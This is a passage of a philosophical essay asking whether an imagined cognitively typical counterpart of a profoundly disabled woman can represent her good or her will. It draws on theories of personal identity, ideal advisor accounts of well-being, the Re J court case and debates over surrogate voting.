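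A third theory, closely associated with Derek Parfit, holds that a person continues to exist through psychological continuity, an overlapping chain of memories, intentions and lasting traits. A woman of 80 may remember nothing of being six, but she remembers being 50, at 50 she remembered being 25, and at 25 she remembered being six. If Ana's abilities grew slowly, she would keep most of her habits and attachments from one month to the next, so she would remain psychologically continuous. If a typical mind appeared overnight, continuity would be much more doubtful. A counterpart who was typical from birth would have none of Ana's memories and perhaps none of her tastes. The two lives would share only a newborn's mind, which has very few psychological features.

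Saul Kripke addressed only possible histories, holding that a person could not have come from a different sperm and egg. Kahn (2025), in *An Identity Crisis in Philosophy*, quotes DeGrazia agreeing that "you would never have come into being" if the two cells you came from had never joined. Parfit held a similar Origin View, which *Heritable human genome editing* applies to embryos created in the laboratory. Identical twins come from the same sperm and egg but are two people, so this requirement is not a complete theory of identity. A shared origin therefore leaves it possible that the counterpart is Ana but does not prove it. Kahn notes that many philosophers share Kripke's intuition, but he argues against it, calling it gamete essentialism.

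The table gives each theory's verdict on three versions of the counterpart.

| Theory | Typical from birth, where Ana's disability is genetic | Typical from birth, where lack of oxygen at birth caused it | Typical after slow change from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olson: same organism | Probably Ana | Ana | Ana |
| McMahan: same embodied mind | Somebody else | Ana, if she was conscious before the injury | Ana |
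| Parfit: psychological continuity | Almost nothing connects the two lives | Almost nothing connects the two lives | Ana, through a chain of small changes |
| Kripke: same sperm and egg | Depends on how the genetic difference arose | Allowed to be Ana | Allowed to be Ana |

### An extra chromosome

Trisomy 21, the presence of a third copy of chromosome 21, causes Down syndrome. Most people with trisomy 21 have a mild or moderate disability, so this method is not mainly for them. The condition is still a useful test of Kripke's requirement because it involves a whole extra chromosome, which can arise at different times. Suppose that Peter, another invented example, has trisomy 21 and, unusually, a profound disability.

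In one version, the extra chromosome came from the egg, which carried two copies instead of one. The simplest way to imagine Peter without it is to imagine that another egg was fertilised that month. On Kripke's view, the resulting child would have been Peter's brother. Alternatively, the chromosomes might have separated correctly while the original egg was forming, leaving nearly everything in it unchanged. Kripke's requirement does not settle whether this would have been the same egg with one chromosome fewer or a different egg.

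In another version, the egg and sperm each had the normal number of chromosomes, and the error happened when a cell divided after fertilisation. Without the error, the child would have come from exactly the same egg and sperm, so on Kripke's view he could have been Peter.

The timing of the error may matter less than it seems to, because embryos that begin with an extra chromosome sometimes lose it in an early division. Even if Peter's came with the egg, he could have begun from the same egg and sperm, lost the chromosome within days and developed typically. So his origin does not rule out a typical Peter, whether the error came before or after fertilisation. An objector would have to show that an embryo that lost the chromosome would no longer be the same embryo.

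Some changes to an embryo's chromosomes may well replace it with a different embryo. Palacios-González (2021), in *Reproductive genome editing interventions are therapeutic, sometimes*, considers it uncontroversial that replacing an embryo's entire Y chromosome with an X would end that embryo's existence and create another. Removing a surplus copy of chromosome 21 seems less drastic, since the embryo keeps the other two. But Palacios-González says only that whether it remains the same embryo depends partly on how extensive the change is. Most philosophers think some genetic changes affect identity more than others but disagree about why, according to So, Joly and Sladek (2026) in *Laypeople's Views on the Narrative Identity and Societal Treatment*.

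The case is much simpler if Ana began with a typical brain and a lack of oxygen damaged it during delivery. Her counterpart would have had the same egg, sperm and genes, and the same brain until that day. McMahan thinks consciousness begins late in pregnancy, so a full-term baby would already have been an embodied mind with the potential for typical cognition. This Ana could have been the typical woman on both his theory and Olson's. Only the psychological continuity test still counts against that conclusion, and very few adults have much psychological connection with the newborns they once were.

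Two women might have the same abilities, tastes and fears, one because of a gene and the other because of an injury at birth. It would be awkward if numerical identity were decisive, because a judge who accepted McMahan's theory could then ask what the injured woman would have chosen but not what the other woman would have chosen. Their carers might not even know which woman had the genetic condition.

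In *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice* (1996), McMahan imagines two infants in adjacent cots, neither of whom will ever develop beyond a newborn's level. One has suffered brain damage, while the other never had the potential for more. On the theory of misfortune that he tentatively favours, only the first is unfortunate, and he admits that this can seem arbitrary. In defence, he supposes that doctors can raise just one of them to typical cognition. He thinks it would seem more important to repair the damaged brain than to enlarge the other.

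He may be right about which infant has lost more, and an injury at birth does make it easier to say that the counterpart would have been Ana. But this doesn't help anyone work out what either infant would have wanted, because neither had any views about medical treatment.

### Does gene therapy cure someone or replace them?

Bioethicists have had a related dispute about genetic treatment before birth. According to *Human germline editing in the era of CRISPR-Cas*, any plausible idea of therapy assumes that the same individual exists before and after treatment. If changing an embryo's genes produces a different person, the change cannot have benefited the child who would otherwise have been ill.

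Noam Zohar argued in 1991 that altering the genome changes personal identity. *Commentary on Zohar's "Prospects for 'genetic therapy'"* (1991) replied with the example of children who have Lesch-Nyhan syndrome or Tay-Sachs disease, severe inherited diseases in which the body lacks an enzyme. If treatment enabled these children to produce the enzyme, they would avoid devastating harm, and it seems absurd to say that they would not benefit. But the commentary concedes that this assumes they would still be the same children, which Zohar denied, and even a very large benefit does not show that they would be.

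Ingmar Persson argued that treating a newly conceived embryo does not change the identity of the person who develops from it, even if we are essentially persons. In *Genetic Therapy, Person-regarding Reasons and the Determination of Identity*, Elliot (1997) explains that if Persson is right, people can have reasons to treat an embryo for the sake of the person who develops from it. Otherwise, the reason would be that a healthier person would exist, whoever that was.

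Douglas and Devolder (2021), in *Gene Editing, Identity and Benefit*, defend a position close to Persson's. They find it plausible that an early embryo is not yet the child. One reason, taken from Persson, is that the embryo can split into twins until about 15 days after fertilisation. But they think that genetic changes at this stage need not change which child will exist.

Their argument starts with a trivial change. Suppose someone alters a gene in an egg, and the only effect is that the resulting man's little finger tingles for five minutes when he is 70. It is hard to believe that this makes him a different man. Next, they imagine an embryo with a gene that would cause serious heart disease at the age of three. Doctors regularly give the embryo a drug that blocks the gene's effect on the heart. The healthy three-year-old seems to be the same child who would otherwise have been ill. If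 blocking the gene does not change who the child is, it is doubtful that editing the gene out would.

This is persuasive about hearts, but Ana's case involves the brain. Suppose the drug blocked a gene that would have kept most of the brain from developing. On Olson's theory, the drug would still have treated the same organism. On McMahan's, the resulting mind would depend on a very different brain, so he could accept the heart example and reject this one. Lesch-Nyhan and Tay-Sachs are closer to Ana's case because both affect the nervous system, but Zohar's critic assumed, without arguing for it, that the children would be the same individuals.

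Douglas and Devolder also point out that parents who decide against editing an embryo with cystic fibrosis may well implant a different embryo. In that case, without editing, the edited child would never have been born, rather than being born ill. For similar reasons, Sparrow (2021), in *Human germline genome editing*, thinks that editing is unlikely to benefit or harm edited individuals for the foreseeable future. This problem concerns what the parents would have done, not whether a child could remain the same person through the change. It does not arise for an adult like Ana, who already exists.

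The debate therefore best supports a defender of the counterpart when the cognitive change comes from treatment after birth. *Genome editing and assisted reproduction* (Cavaliere, 2018) contrasts the disputed case of embryos with gene therapy on an adult, who remains the same person. *Enhancement Technologies and Human Identity* (DeGrazia, 2005) concludes that a sound account of identity largely refutes the broader claim that enhancing people is inherently wrong for reasons of identity. A treatment that improved Ana's cognition would be much easier to describe as happening to Ana than a change to the embryo she developed from.

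### Slow change in someone who already exists

Moret, who proposes extrapolating the wants of every sentient being, had to answer a version of the identity objection. Roman Yampolskiy, a critic of CEV, had argued that extrapolating humanity's values very far would amount to replacing humanity. Present people would not accept the extrapolated values, he argued, so a system that imposed them would have to modify or replace those people, who would then cease to exist.

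Moret replies that the upgrades would change only models, so the real Ana would be unaffected. This fully answers the worry that extrapolation would destroy her. It does not address the objection about whose wants the model represents, because a model can leave Ana unharmed and still be a model of somebody else.

His other reply is more relevant. Following Nick Bostrom's work on human enhancement and Paez and Magaña's on animals, he argues that even radical improvements can preserve identity. On the view that we are organisms, they need only leave the body's life processes intact. On the view that we continue psychologically, Moret lists conditions under which they would be compatible with survival:

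- The changes add or improve capacities without sacrificing existing ones.
- They happen gradually over a long period, and the individual can still use the old capacities from time to time.
- The individual keeps her memories, many of her basic desires and dispositions, and many of her relationships.
- She freely and competently chooses each step, and the change fits the story of her life as she understands it.

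An animal cannot satisfy the last condition, and neither could Ana at the beginning. For animals, Paez and Magaña instead require that the process not undermine the animal's control over its own life. This requirement doesn't depend on species, so it could apply to Ana, but it is a fairly weak substitute for consent.

Suppose a treatment improves Ana's cognition over ten years. After a year she recognises more words. After three, she can ask for the pool by name and say that she doesn't want a stranger to wash her. By the seventh year she can remember last summer and plan for the next, and by the tenth she can discuss an operation with her doctors. Throughout, she has had baths and listened to her music, and some of the same people still look after her. It would not be sensible to pick any month and say that Ana died then and a stranger took her place. Olson, McMahan and a defender of psychological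 continuity could all agree that she is the same individual, and her origin has not changed.

The conditions fit this version much better than the counterparts people usually imagine. The judges who imagined a patient with a brief lucid interval gave her a typical mind all at once, and a counterpart who was typical from birth would keep none of Ana's memories. Either might still be the same person, since Moret presents the conditions as sufficient but not necessary for survival, but his reply gives no support for thinking so. A designer relying on it would have to make Ana's model learn gradually, in simulated baths and with simulated carers.

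Even then, the model's opinions might draw very little on Ana's own mind. Suppose, as a simplification, that her mind now contains 100 memories, tastes and attachments, and that the treatment preserves them all and adds 900. All of Ana's mind has survived, but by another measure the change is enormous, because only 10 per cent of the later mind comes from the earlier one. When this woman considers an operation, she may remember being afraid when strangers held her down, but she will also rely on what she has since learned about death, work, friendship and the odds of recovery, and most of that will come from the 900.

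The identity test also allows many different sets of additions. Ana could learn very different things in those ten years, just as she could have in a typical childhood, and still satisfy nearly every condition on Moret's list. Depending on what she learned, she might accept the treatment or refuse it, and she would still be Ana. Showing that the counterpart is numerically identical to Ana therefore removes one objection but doesn't establish what Ana would choose.

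### An adult with a past self

The idea of a typical person inside or behind a disability comes more naturally when the person used to have typical cognition. Thomas Nagel imagined a brain injury that leaves an intelligent adult in the condition of a contented infant. McMahan similarly imagines that the philosopher Bertrand Russell has a stroke that destroys most of his mental abilities. He compares Russell with a man born with a severe cognitive disability who has the same level of well-being. McMahan thinks most people would consider Russell more unfortunate, even if both men are content.

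Russell and the other man differ in their histories, because Russell had extraordinary abilities and lost them, whereas the other man never had them. An infant with a birth injury is between the two, having lost only the potential for such abilities. McMahan thinks that losing an ability is worse than losing the potential for it, and that restoring Russell's brain would matter even more than repairing the infant's.

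Russell's family can also ask what he thought when he was cognitively typical, because he lived that way for decades, wrote books and quarrelled with people who could describe his opinions. His family might disagree about how much authority those opinions should have now, but they would not have to invent them, as anyone would have to for Ana or for the man McMahan compares with Russell.

Lord Eldon's lunatics, who might recover their reason, were in Russell's position, and so was the patient with dementia for whom later judges imagined a lucid interval. It made sense to imagine each of them as restored. Imagining Ana as restored would suggest that she had lost a competent self, but she never had one, even if her disability came from an injury at birth, and even if every theory in the table agrees that she could have been a typical woman.

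### The same woman with other concerns

McMahan (2009) later separates being the same individual from sharing that individual's interests in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*. He assumes that a fetus and the adult it develops into are one individual, provided the fetus is already conscious. He also accepts that someone with a radical cognitive limitation could acquire typical capacities and still exist, but he denies that such a person has a strong interest in acquiring them.

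McMahan argues that an individual's present interest in a future good depends partly on how closely she is psychologically connected to her future self who will enjoy it. He calls this a time-relative interest. Someone who expects a holiday next month will probably remember looking forward to it, and will still have most of her present plans and friends. A radically cognitively limited adult would have very few such connections to herself as a cognitively typical adult. McMahan therefore heavily discounts her present interest in that later life, however good it would be.

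McMahan still thinks there is a strong reason to provide the enhancement, but he calls it impersonal because it doesn't depend on the benefit to any particular individual. He compares two choices. In the first, parents can have a child with a radical cognitive limitation or a different child without it. In the second, someone can ensure that a particular future fetus receives an enhancement that will give it typical capacities. The same individual exists in both outcomes only in the second choice. McMahan thinks the reason to bring about the typical life is equally strong in both choices, so identity by itself adds almost nothing. He writes that "mere identity without any significant psychological continuity" cannot support a significant personal reason.

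The discount implies that the reason not to give a healthy fetus a radical cognitive limitation is weak, so far as it depends on the interests of the fetus or of the limited adult it would become. McMahan admits that many people will reject this, and calls results of this kind "highly counterintuitive". A parent whose baby suffered brain damage because of a careless doctor would surely think the doctor had done the baby a terrible wrong. Anyone who agrees with the parent has a reason to distrust the discount.

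But an opponent of the counterpart doesn't need McMahan's view of interests. She can agree that a treatment that gradually gave Ana typical cognition would benefit her enormously, and that she would still be Ana afterward. She need only add that Ana does not yet have the opinions she would form along the way. Similarly, a baby who will become a Catholic at 25 is the same individual as that adult, but she is not a Catholic at six months, and most people don't think she would be one if she could speak.

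The objection that the counterpart would be a numerically different person is therefore weak. It fails on all four theories if the counterpart develops gradually from the person as they are today, although Kripke's requirement only allows them to be the same person and does not establish that they are. It also fails on most of the theories if an injury at birth caused the disability. The objection is serious only if the counterpart is typical from birth and the cause is genetic, and even then it depends on disputed claims about which genes or gametes a person could not have existed without.

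The objection is much stronger in its practical form, but it does not apply equally to everything the counterpart wants. A woman who had changed slowly might still love warm water and hate being touched by strangers, and those would be Ana's concerns as much as hers. The same would not be true of her view on whether another year of life was worth months of pain. After ten years of treatment, she could tell her doctors to stop, and they would have to listen because it would be Ana's decision about her own body. But they could not conclude from this that Ana had wanted them to stop ten years earlier.

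## Would an unimpaired self judge the actual person's good well?

Ana's doctors could still ask that woman for advice. She could not tell them what Ana had wanted ten years earlier, but she might know what had been good for Ana, just as a man of 50 may know that leaving school at 15 was bad for him even though he was eager to leave. If the counterpart really is Ana, is well informed and reasons carefully, her opinion would be worth having, unless typical cognition itself makes her a poor judge of a life without it.

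### Copying the informed self or taking its advice

Philosophers started to idealise people because actual desires are often a poor guide to what is good for someone. A man may want to drink a glass of bleach because he thinks it is water. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a forum post comparing this part of philosophy with Yudkowsky's proposal, considers the obvious fix, that something is good for a person if he would want it when fully informed. But this gives the wrong answer even in trivial cases. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but his fully informed self has no wish to look it up because he already knows.

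In 1986, Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he considered his present situation with full and vivid information about himself and his circumstances, and without errors of reasoning. For example, an informed self who knows when a film starts would want his actual self, who doesn't know, to look it up. Rosati (1995) named such theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts and counted earlier versions by Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls and Richard Brandt among them. LessWrong lists Railton's theory among the closest antecedents of extrapolated volition.

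Let A be the actual person, A⁺ the informed version, and *x* something A might have or do. There are two ways to use A⁺:

- **Example:** *x* is good for A if A⁺ wants *x* in A⁺'s own life.
- **Advice:** *x* is good for A if A⁺ wants *x* for A, given A's tastes, abilities and circumstances.

Railton's formula is of the second kind, which Shemmer (2011) calls the advice model in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*. It needs a small adjustment for Ana, because she needs some things she cannot want. She has no idea what an antibiotic is, for example, so her adviser has to say what others should give her as well as what she should want.

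The two methods give similar answers for most people, because A and A⁺ have similar lives, but very different answers for Ana. Her counterpart might want novels, a career and a flat of her own, and copying those wants would give Ana books she can't read. But if the counterpart knew Ana well and were choosing for her, she might ask for a bath deep enough to float in, the right music when Ana is restless, and helpers who let Ana see their hands before they touch her. The Massachusetts court used the advice method when it asked what Saikewicz would decide if he were competent but took his actual incompetence into account.

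The advice model therefore avoids the crude objection that a typical person's wants are useless to someone with a profound disability, because the counterpart can want many things that would mean nothing to Ana and still give sensible advice about her.

### What the extra information is for

It is less clear why the adviser's opinion should carry authority. The philosopher David Enoch raised this problem for everyone who idealises desires, and Sobel replied to him in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009). Enoch compared idealising a desire to charging the battery in a watch. Charging it makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch, so the watch can be wrong. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and there would be nothing to improve. Enoch argued that, in the same way, improving someone's desires makes sense only if there is already a fact about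 her good that her desires might not match, in which case her desires are not what makes things good for her.

Sobel answers that information helps a desire fit its object. A woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart may not realise that they are incompatible, so the marriage she wants differs from the one she would get. Someone else may have no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tried it. In both cases, the facts that matter are about what the marriage or the fruit would be like, and one can learn them without first deciding what is good for anybody. Sobel compares this to a careful ice cream tasting, where the organisers cleanse the taster's palate and vary the order of the flavours without needing to know in advance which flavour should win.

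This is a good answer to Enoch, but it justifies only part of what the unimpaired counterpart adds. Cleansing a taster's palate helps us find out what she likes, but giving her someone else's tongue would not. In the treatment case, the information has to come with some added cognition, because Ana has no concept of her own future. But the counterpart also has ambitions, a taste for novels, and opinions about which lives are worth living. None of these makes the counterpart's forecast of Ana's next year more accurate, so Sobel's answer gives no reason to defer to them.

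A guardian might not care whether the adviser's wants make something good for Ana, as long as they are a reliable sign of it. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* uses this distinction to defend CEV. Railton was trying to define a person's good, so a single wrong answer would count against his theory, but a designer who uses extrapolation to estimate someone's good can accept some errors. That is fair, but anyone relying on an estimate needs a way to check it. Ana's carers can check advice about the pool but not about the treatment.

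### Comparing lives from the inside

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach was unworkable, although by 2009 he considered informed-desire theories the most plausible available. An adviser has to know what different lives are like to compare them, and Sobel thought that some lives can be known only by living them. But living one life may make it impossible to experience another properly. For example, a person who has had many kisses cannot find out what a first kiss is like for someone who has never kissed anyone.

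Sobel considered an adviser who lives each possible life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and gets all the memories back at the end. By then she has the outlook of someone who has lived many lives, so she may misjudge a life that felt very different when she lived it. He also thought the process might drive her mad.

A counterpart who had slowly gained typical cognition would have an advantage over most advisers, since she would once have lived as Ana. But she would now think of a bath as one of thousands and know that she could have another tomorrow. She might be unable to recall how a bath felt when she was not thinking about tomorrow at all, and might misinterpret what she did remember. A counterpart who had been typical from birth would have no memory of living as Ana.

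Rosati argues that some choices change a person's character, as Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. Choosing a flavour of ice cream leaves a person's tastes as they were, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of "resolute obtuseness" means developing some sensibilities and stifling others. To appreciate either life fully, she must already be a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so much from one to the other that she would have no settled personality with which to prefer either. Norlin thinks Rosati has shown that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible.

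Ana differs from her counterpart more than a sympathetic person differs from an obtuse one. Her counterpart could not fully take on Ana's point of view without losing the ability to give advice, so as an adviser she would be judging Ana's life partly from outside, as Ana's carers already do.

*Against utilitarianism*, an outline of Sobel's argument with replies to it, questions his assumption that the adviser must never make a mistake. One reader points out there that anybody can tell a day reading a good book is better than a day being beaten up by angry baboons. In the two academic replies the outline describes, Stephen Campbell would accept a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise, and Anton Tupa thinks an adviser can assess a life from facts about it without adopting its point of view.

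These replies are enough for the easy questions about Ana. Nobody needs to have been Ana to know that gentle handling is better for her than rough handling. The decision about treatment is harder because the adviser has to compare how bad the pain would be for Ana with how good the extra time would be. Two advisers could agree on every medical fact and still disagree about this, and neither could settle it from their own experience.

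Sobel also pointed out that a person's outlook changes over time, so each of us has many idealised selves, whose advice may conflict. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* suggests putting them in a parliament, an idea from Nick Bostrom. A computer would simulate versions of the person who had developed in different ways, and some of them would vote and make trades. This avoids the amnesia problem, because no member has to live more than one life. But every member of Ana's parliament would be a woman with typical cognition, and none would be living a life like hers.

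### Better off dead

Sobel's last objection is the most serious one for Ana. An idealised self who is used to a much better life might see the actual self as we might see ourselves after an accident that caused severe mental damage, and conclude that the actual self would be better off dead. Sobel accepts that death is sometimes good for a person, but he worries that the idealised self might reach this conclusion only because the actual self's life is so much worse than her own.

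In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky traces the problem to the way people evaluate gains and losses. People judge both from their current position, and a loss typically hurts 2 to 2.5 times as much as an equal gain pleases. This could mislead Ana's adviser. Suppose, on an invented scale where 0 is a life with no value to the person living it, that Ana's life is worth 40 to her and the counterpart's is worth 90. When the counterpart imagines becoming Ana, she sees a loss of 50, which may feel like 100. If she thinks of death as nothing, she scores it at 0, so death seems better to her than a life worth 40. Her mistake is to measure Ana's life from 90 and death from 0. If she measured both from 90, death would be a loss of 90 and Ana's life a loss of only 50.

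When the actual self is a typical adult, the objection depends on a guess about a superior being whom nobody has met. *Against utilitarianism* says it is obvious anthropomorphism to think such a being would despise us. That reply is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to Ana, whose counterpart is supposed to be human. Sobel mentioned brain damage only as an analogy, but Ana's counterpart would actually be comparing a typical life with one of profound cognitive disability, and might well pity Ana as most people would pity McMahan's Bertrand Russell after his stroke, although Ana never had the abilities he lost.

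If a computer model of a typical adult recommended his death, he could reject the advice, say that he enjoyed his life, and ask someone to turn the model off. Ana can show that she enjoys her life, but she can't argue with a guardian who thinks the model is more reliable than she is.

Another commenter on the post replies to Sobel that an adviser who knew of a much better life would recommend raising the actual person to that level, not killing her. But nobody can give Ana typical cognition, so her adviser must choose among what carers and doctors can do, and the worry that the adviser might recommend death applies to that choice.

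Yudkowsky's own solution is to change how the extrapolated self evaluates lives. It would rank the experiences the original person could have without using its own position as the baseline, and use an accurate model of her to predict her reaction to each. It could then recognise that what looks like a small improvement from its own position would be a large and joyful one for her. This would correct the mistake in the example and make Ana's reactions, rather than her counterpart's feelings about her life, the main evidence of how good that life is for her.

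### A child who had known no other life

The English Court of Appeal faced this danger in *Re J (A Minor)* (1991). J was born prematurely in May 1990 and suffered brain damage around the time of birth. He needed a mechanical ventilator, which distressed him, and went back on one in September after he had convulsions and stopped breathing. Even on the most optimistic forecast, his life would be much shorter than usual, all four limbs would be severely paralysed, and he would probably be unable to see, hear or speak. Doctors expected him to feel pain normally. He was not dying, but could stop breathing again at any time.

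A judge had approved a medical recommendation against ventilating J again, and the Official Solicitor appealed on J's behalf. The Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal, *In re J*, in October 1990. It recognised a strong presumption in favour of preserving life, but held that J's best interests came first, even though he was not terminally ill. Lord Donaldson, the presiding judge, said a court had to consider the pain and quality of life the child could expect, as well as the suffering the treatment itself would cause.

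The judges took the assumed viewpoint of J himself, who had known no other life, rather than asking whether they would want to live as he did. Lord Donaldson observed that very severely disabled people can find a life rewarding when others would think it intolerable. Lord Justice Taylor's test was whether J would consider his life tolerable if he were capable of sound judgement.

This changes the starting point of the comparison. A child who has never seen anything doesn't experience each day as a loss of sight. On the invented scale, the judges were trying to measure J's life from 0 instead of from the value of their own lives. Glover takes a similar view of fertility treatment decisions in *How Should We Think About the Interests of the Child?*, where he makes the child's own likely viewpoint central and asks whether the child will have a life he or she could value.

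But J's viewpoint is hard to combine with sound judgement. A child who could judge whether his life was tolerable would know a good deal about other lives, including that most people can see. To apply Taylor's test, a judge has to imagine that J can reason like an adult but doesn't make a comparison that most adults would make. As in the Saikewicz case, the judge chooses which of the imagined person's reasons count. The remaining reasons are mostly about the actual J, such as his pain, his distress on the ventilator and whatever he was able to enjoy.

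The assumed viewpoint does not always favour treatment, either. The court accepted that J's doctors could withhold ventilation, because the procedure would add to his suffering and might bring him little benefit. The case for keeping Ana alive would be much stronger under the same approach, since she has water, music and people she is attached to. The approach would not determine how much pain she should go through for more of them.

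### What the adviser may add

Rosati's other requirement is that a person's good must connect with something she cares about. In Norlin's example, a woman who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her is obsessed with chocolate. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, finds it appealing that a person's good should depend on something in herself, partly because it is otherwise unclear why she should take an interest in it. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations a full-information theory removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as we do. Ana's counterpart lacks those limitations, so she may not value things as Ana does.

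The requirement would be too strict if it covered only what Ana cares about now. She doesn't care about antibiotics, and had no interest in the pool before she saw it. In a later paper, Sobel suggests a better version: something can be good for a person if it would appeal to her once she knew what it was like. Butter pecan ice cream can be good for a man who would enjoy it, even if he has never heard of it. An antibiotic can meet a similar condition indirectly, because it ends a pain that Ana already wants to stop.

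Defenders of the adviser can bring it closer to the actual person in several ways, which differ in how much typical cognition contributes. One is to add only information. A reader commenting on Arbital's entry on CEV proposes giving the better self only the knowledge and skills that the actual self could acquire with enough time and resources. The better self would then see the actual person as misinformed, not as disabled or hopeless, and would have no reason to recommend death. Norlin similarly suggests that full information could mean everything the person is capable of knowing. Both suggestions work well for a typical adult. But no amount of time would give Ana language, so her adviser would be Ana with a few more experiences, such as an afternoon in the pool. Typical cognition would contribute nothing, and the adviser would have no opinion about the treatment.

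A second approach keeps typical cognition but requires the adviser to care about the actual person. According to another comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, simulated advisers without this concern might be selfish, or might decide that the actual person wasn't them and treat her life as entertainment. A caring adviser would use her cognition to understand the illness, foresee the side effects and plan Ana's care. But she could still make the mistake Sobel feared, since someone who loves Ana may sincerely believe that death would be a mercy. The designer would also have to supply the adviser's concern, because Ana has never thought about her own future. Such an adviser would have much the same qualifications as a good guardian.

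The most promising condition is that the advice must fit how Ana actually responds, or would respond, to what it recommends for her. Noggle's *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition behind it, that the standards for judging a person's life should not be completely alien to her own ends. *A Theory of Bioethics* (2021) likewise ties enjoyment and the satisfaction of desires to the "lived, self-caring perspective" of a conscious subject. Under this condition, the adviser can recommend the pool and the antibiotic but not the novels. She also can't recommend death on the ground that Ana will never have a career.

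Typical cognition would still help with foresight and with adding up effects over time. Suppose the treatment lasts 12 weeks, with three very bad days a week, and has a 40 per cent chance of giving Ana one extra year. She would have 36 very bad days in exchange for an average of 146 extra days. If *b* is how bad one of those days is for her, *g* is how good an ordinary day is, and days simply add up, the treatment is worth having when

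36*b* < 146*g*, or *b*/*g* < about 4.1.

Either the counterpart or a nurse could do this sum. Estimating *b* and *g* is harder, and the counterpart's own feelings about pain and long life are not evidence of either. It would be more useful to know whether Ana still enjoys her bath on the evening after a hospital visit, and how many days pass before she lets a new helper touch her.

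## Can the result count as the person's own voice?

A nurse who has watched Ana for years might estimate both quantities well, reach the right decision about the treatment, and so serve Ana's interests. But the best reason for modelling an unimpaired counterpart was to give Ana a say, and a good decision by somebody else does not do that.

The difference between serving someone's interests and representing their will is easiest to see when the two conflict. Suppose a man is suing his former employer and turns down a generous settlement because he wants a judge to hear what happened. If his lawyer accepts the money anyway, she may have served his interests, but she has not represented his will. If she follows his instructions and loses the case, she has represented his will even though the result harmed his interests. Anyone can be right about what is in his interests, but a person speaks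 for him only if the decision comes from him.

An imagined adviser who recommends what is good for Ana claims only to serve her interests. Judges and designers have usually made the stronger claim that the counterpart expresses the person's own will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, substituted judgment is an attempt to respect a patient's autonomy by reconstructing the decision the patient would have made. The Massachusetts courts held that Joseph Saikewicz would have refused chemotherapy and that Brandon would have approved of the shocks. If designers added Ana's counterpart to CEV, they would count its volition as Ana's own.

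### Guardians in the voting booth

In *The capabilities of people with cognitive disabilities* (2009), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that people like Ana are equal citizens, who should be legally entitled to political and civil rights on equal terms as well as medical care, housing and education. Many people with cognitive disabilities can tell a guardian whom they want to vote for. When someone can't form a view about the candidates at all, Nussbaum would let the guardian vote on her behalf and in her interests, much as guardians already manage property and sign contracts. The guardian could also sit on a jury in her place. Otherwise, Nussbaum argues, a large group of citizens do not count, because nobody weighs their interests. For example, a council could close Ana's warm pool without losing any votes from the people who enjoy it most.

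Nussbaum's guardian votes to keep the pool because the actual Ana loves water, so he does not have to imagine a typical Ana. Interests of this kind changed the result in the imagined village. But Nussbaum also presents the guardian's vote as a way for Ana to exercise her own right. Her proposal therefore raises the same question as the counterpart does, which is whether the result can count as Ana's own voice.

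The literary scholar Michael Bérubé, whose son Jamie has Down syndrome, responded to Nussbaum at a conference in 2008. In *More untimely stuff about disability* (2008), he reports that he had no problem with surrogate voting but asked what guardians should do about a person's right to choose badly, such as by eating too many doughnuts. His published reply, *Equality, freedom, and/or justice for all*, adds that surrogacy poses a challenge to disability studies, which tends to emphasise disabled people representing themselves.

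Wasserman and McMahan, in *Cognitive Surrogacy, Assisted Participation, and Moral Status*, accept that assistance can help most people with cognitive disabilities exercise their political rights. They reject Nussbaum's proposal only for people who lack self-consciousness and practical reason (the capacity to work out what to do).

Wasserman and McMahan first question whether the argument for surrogate voting is consistent. If Ana needs a surrogate voter because politics affects her interests, then so do wolves, which would benefit from votes against politicians who support hunting them from helicopters. And if denying Ana a vote violates her human dignity, a 12-year-old has a stronger complaint, since he understands more and may have more at stake. Yet no country gives children surrogate voters, and few people think this demeans them. Children will be able to vote later, but Wasserman and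 McMahan point out that nobody would tell 30-year-olds to wait until they were 50.

They are right that promising someone rights later does not give them rights now. But everyone passes through childhood, so a minimum voting age treats people equally over their whole lives, whereas Ana's exclusion would be permanent. The comparison with children shows only that a person can have full moral status without having a vote.

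### Whose act is it?

Their main objection is that a surrogate could not give Ana a vote even if the law allowed him to try. They argue that a surrogate's act counts as another person's own only if that person guides or endorses it. Similarly, moving a woman's arm in a way she enjoys helps her to move it only if she contributes to the movement, directs it or authorises it. If a physiotherapist floats Ana in a pool and sweeps her arms through the water, the physiotherapist is moving her arms, even though Ana may love it.

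Similarly, a guardian who votes for the candidate who will save the pool may do Ana a lot of good, but Ana has not voted. Wasserman and McMahan think a vote is more than an expression of preference, because it is a decision based on a judgement. The guardian can't be carrying out Ana's decision if she had no part in making it.

Nussbaum had argued that any reason for excluding people like Ana would also exclude voters who are docile or who know nothing about the candidates. Wasserman and McMahan reply that those people vote badly, whereas Ana cannot vote at all. They also discuss the right to choose badly, which Bérubé had raised. An ordinary citizen may vote for a charming candidate who will harm her, or not vote. A guardian who did either on Ana's behalf would fail in his duty to her, so he can exercise only a right to vote sensibly, which is narrower than the right other citizens have.

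Juries are a harder case for Nussbaum, because a guardian could bring only Ana's interests, and jurors swear to set personal interests aside. Jurors must still judge the evidence in their own way, but Ana has no views about witnesses for him to pass on. If he distrusted a loud witness because loud voices upset her, he would be biased. He could tell the other jurors how people mistreat those with severe disabilities, but he would be describing what he had seen as a carer. He would therefore be replacing Ana on the jury rather than representing her.

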